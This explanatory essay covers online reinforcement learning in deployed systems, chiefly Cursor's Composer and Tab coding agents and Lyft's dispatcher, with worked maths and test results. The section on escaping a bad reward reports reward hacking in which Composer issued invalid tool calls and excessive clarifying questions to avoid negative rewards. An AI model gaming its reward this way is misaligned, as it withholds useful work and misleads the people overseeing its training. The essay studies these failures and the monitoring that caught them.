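Even when a robot's new policy is trained in a data centre, the robot usually has to pause while someone installs it. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can start the new version on other machines, send requests there and then shut down the old one, so customers never lose service. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Lyft, which matches drivers with passengers, have both trained agents on live customer activity in this way.

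### How one checkpoint replaces another

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files, searches the code and runs terminal commands. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate services for training the model, running it, simulating coding tasks and evaluating checkpoints. During Composer 2's training, some of the other services failed completely at times, but the training job continued.

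Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which would take up about 520 gigabytes at four bits each. After each training step, the software sends out only the differences from the previous version, which compress to a few gigabytes. Fireworks runs the model for Cursor's training, and its *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that distributing a checkpoint to data centres around the world takes a few minutes. Switching to the new version can take well under a minute, because most of the work happens in the background. For agents that learn from live users, Fireworks offers to update the running copies in turn.

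To evaluate a checkpoint, Cursor moves graphics processors to a separate installation that reproduces what users would see. This uses computing power but doesn't interrupt service, so Balloch's objection about withdrawal hardly applies.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer learns mainly from simulated coding tasks. A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer well, but not the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe how Cursor also trains the agent on its real users:

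1. **Collect.** Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these interactions.
2. **Reward.** Software converts the users' responses into rewards. Most tasks are short, so a response usually comes within an hour of a suggested edit.
3. **Update.** The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's parameters and changes them.
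4. **Evaluate.** The new checkpoint goes through several test suites, which look for significant losses of performance.
5. **Release.** If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The cycle has no step for detecting whether anything has changed, because training continues either way.

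One of the test suites, CursorBench, contains tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. In the version used for Composer 2, the median request is only 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code. The suite can reveal that an update has damaged existing skills, but it can test whether the model handles a very recent change only if someone has added a suitable task.

Five hours is also only the time from a change to the first update. Full recovery may take more than one update cycle, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many the model needs to adjust to a sudden change.

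### Why old records can mislead the model

Cursor first used this approach for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

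0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes actions with high rewards more probable. The direction of the update comes from the formula

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, J is the average reward, and π is the probability of action a in situation s. E is an average over the actions that the current model takes. Data from the current model are called on-policy.

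An invented example shows what can go wrong with older data. Suppose the model can offer suggestion A, with an average reward of 0.5, or suggestion B, with an average reward of 0.4. It offered A 20% of the time when Cursor collected the data, but after several updates it offers A 80% of the time. Let the probability of offering A be π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises with the parameter θ. After the updates, the gradient of log π is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

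- With new data, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × 0.4 = 0.016.
- With old data, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.8) × 0.4 = −0.236.

The new data correctly push the model towards A, but the old data push it back towards B only because they contain so many examples of it.

Engineers can correct for this by weighting each old record by the action's current probability divided by its earlier one. Here, each record of A would get a weight of 4 and each record of B a weight of 1/4, which restores the estimate of 0.016. But if the model has changed a lot, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate.

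Cursor's solution is to release new versions quickly and collect new data. In 2025, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather data for the next step. At that rate, about 33 million requests arrive in two hours, though not all lead to a suggestion. Composer also needs large batches because its feedback is noisy.

Behdin and colleagues point out that the need for on-policy data comes from the learning method, not from changes in the world. The laundry-folding robots trained with RECAP, for example, also learn from records of earlier policies. For Cursor, the requirement is also useful because data from the last few hours reflect recent changes in users' code and habits.

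### The reported improvements

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. All the figures in the table come from Cursor, which gives no sample sizes or margins of error for them.

| System | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| Composer 1.5 | User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
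| Composer 1.5 | Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |
| Tab | Suggestions shown | −21% |
| Tab | Share of suggestions accepted | +28% |

If both Tab figures describe the same use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted about a fifth less often.

The gain in lasting edits is harder to interpret, because an agent can raise this percentage by avoiding difficult work. Suppose it makes 80 easy edits, of which 90% last, and 20 risky ones, of which 40% last. In total, 80 of its 100 edits last. If it declines to make ten of the risky edits, 76 of 90 last, and the rate rises to 84% although users get fewer useful edits. Cursor does not report how many edits each version made in the test. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

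These tests also measure general improvement, so they show that frequent updates can be useful but not how well the system would recover from a sudden, novel change.

### Two ways to escape a bad reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a good reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases in Composer's training on real users.

The first concerned tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads files or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

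In the policy-gradient formula, discarding a record has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call, whose record is discarded, is the better choice. Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing has the same effect, but its designers wanted it to show nothing at times. Cursor fixed the problem with broken calls by counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered it.

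In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit how often Composer asked them, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing. It has not published the new function.

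Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more opportunities for reward hacking in live use, but is less likely to get away with it because real users notice bad work. Users can supply evidence that a simulator lacks, but in the case of the broken calls, Cursor's software discarded it before it reached the model. Users' complaints help only if the reward includes them or an engineer investigates.

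Simulated training has similar problems. While training Composer 2, Cursor found the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor used AI agents as monitoring tools and found more reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5, the next version, on artificial tasks.

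### The need for a measure outside the reward

A robot that learns after every action, as with Stream-AC, has no separate evaluation step. If it learned an equivalent of the broken tool call, its reward would improve while its work got worse. Domberg and Schildbach's program stops training when its internal measures settle, so it could then end training as if the robot had finished learning. Somebody has to track a result that the reward leaves out, such as the number of tasks the robot attempts, and must be able to stop the training or restore an earlier checkpoint.

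Even with an evaluation before each release, performance can decline slowly if engineers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose the test accepts a 1% fall in the rate of editing. A five-hour cycle produces 67 versions in two weeks. If each just passes, the rate falls to 0.99⁶⁷, or about 51%, of its starting value. Engineers can catch this decline by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

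RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training a code-completion model on live feedback. Before a new model goes into production, the system uses an A/B test to check whether users accept a larger share of the new model's suggestions. A model could pass by making only a few very safe suggestions, so engineers should also check how many it makes.

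### Lyft's dispatcher

Lyft's dispatcher changes some of its estimates during operation without testing each new set. Every few seconds, it decides which available drivers to send to which waiting passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft redesigned the dispatcher after the COVID-19 pandemic upset the balance between supply and demand. Sébastien Martin, one of the developers, recalls in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that adjusting the old algorithm was much harder than expected.

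Earlier reinforcement learning systems for this task trained on stored records and then kept their estimates fixed for an extended period, such as a week. Lyft's new dispatcher learns from each match. It estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a particular place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a match it applies the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)).

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination and d is the trip length. As in Stream-AC, γ is the discount factor, α is the step size and the bracketed term is the temporal-difference error.

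Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. A driver there gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. Without discounting, the error is 45 + 200 − 225 = $20, so with α = 0.05 the Oakland estimate rises by $1. When a driver waits without a passenger, r is 0, and the estimate usually falls a little.

The dispatcher then uses the estimates to give each possible match a weight:

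w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where p is the probability of a cancellation. It selects the combination of matches with the highest total weight, with at most one passenger per driver. If a driver's present position is worth $180, a $15 trip to a place worth $200 has a weight of 35, ignoring discounting and cancellations. A $20 trip to a place worth $150 has a weight of −10, so the cheaper trip is the better match.

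Azagirre and colleagues made each value a weighted sum of simpler ones for map squares, times of day and types of vehicle. They decided against a deep neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such an important system. Engineers can display the values on a map and see, for example, that only central San Francisco has a high value at night. As with Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients, learning changes only one part of the system, and the rules for combining matches stay the same.

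In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand grew and drivers were scarce, and were close to the previous week's again a few days later. This shows that the estimates respond to changes in supply and demand. But New Year's Eve comes every year, so it is not a novelty in Balloch's sense, and the graph does not show how much the higher estimates improved the matches.

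### Switching a whole city back and forth

Lyft could not use an ordinary A/B test, because both groups of passengers would have shared the same streets and drivers. If the new algorithm moved drivers to better places for one group, the other group would have benefited too.

Instead, the company ran switchback tests, which alternate between two algorithms for everyone in a region. In a simplified version, the software randomly assigns one algorithm to the first hour and the other to the next. A week later it reverses the order, so that each algorithm runs during the same hours of the week. The analysis leaves out data from around each switch.

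Real tests needed longer periods, of more than four hours. The new algorithm can reposition drivers only by giving them trips, so most measures took two to three hours to settle. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but at most 42 four-hour ones, which is one reason Lyft ran the test for a month.

During the 2021 tests, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. The company introduced the algorithm everywhere later in 2021.

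The switchback tests are good evidence that the new dispatcher beat the old one, but they do not isolate the benefit of learning during operation. The new algorithm also took drivers' future earnings into account, which the old one did not. A dispatcher that used the same kind of estimates but was trained offline once a week might have achieved part of the gain.

Lyft tested the learning procedure rather than every set of estimates it would produce. This was reasonable because a poor match usually wastes a few minutes or loses a fare, and the company could return to the old algorithm, as it had done repeatedly during the tests. However, Martin points out that the dispatcher's constant learning makes it difficult for a team testing new prices to keep everything else the same.

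### Users still meet the change first

Balloch's objection about data applies to both companies. If a new version of a programming library renames a command, Composer may keep writing the old name until enough users have rejected its edits. When demand suddenly moves to another part of a city, Lyft's dispatcher learns this from requests it may have handled badly. Both systems shorten the wait for data collected after a change, but their users still have to rely on an outdated policy during that wait.

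Having many users shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures. In the example with five keys, a single agent that remembers its mistakes fails twice on average. If a thousand agents each try a random key at the same moment, at least one almost certainly finds the right key immediately, but about 800 fail. A software company can accept this if each failure delays a user by a few seconds, but a manufacturer of heavy robots could not accept 800 dropped loads.

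Most robots also lack a large group of similar users, and FERT worked badly with small fleets. Even Cursor could face a milder form of this problem, since it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each version would have fewer users to learn from.

Few robots receive feedback as quick and clear as a user keeping an edit or a rider paying a fare. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to take longer to reach Composer, too, as it takes on tasks that last for hours, although it should be clearer because users will judge a complete result.

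Mistakes in code are often easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. But a terminal command can delete data for good, and a security flaw can remain in the code for months even though the edit that introduced it was rewarded as a success. Lasting damage is a more common risk with robots. Restoring yesterday's checkpoint corrects the robot's policy but does not repair a broken gripper or an injured hand.
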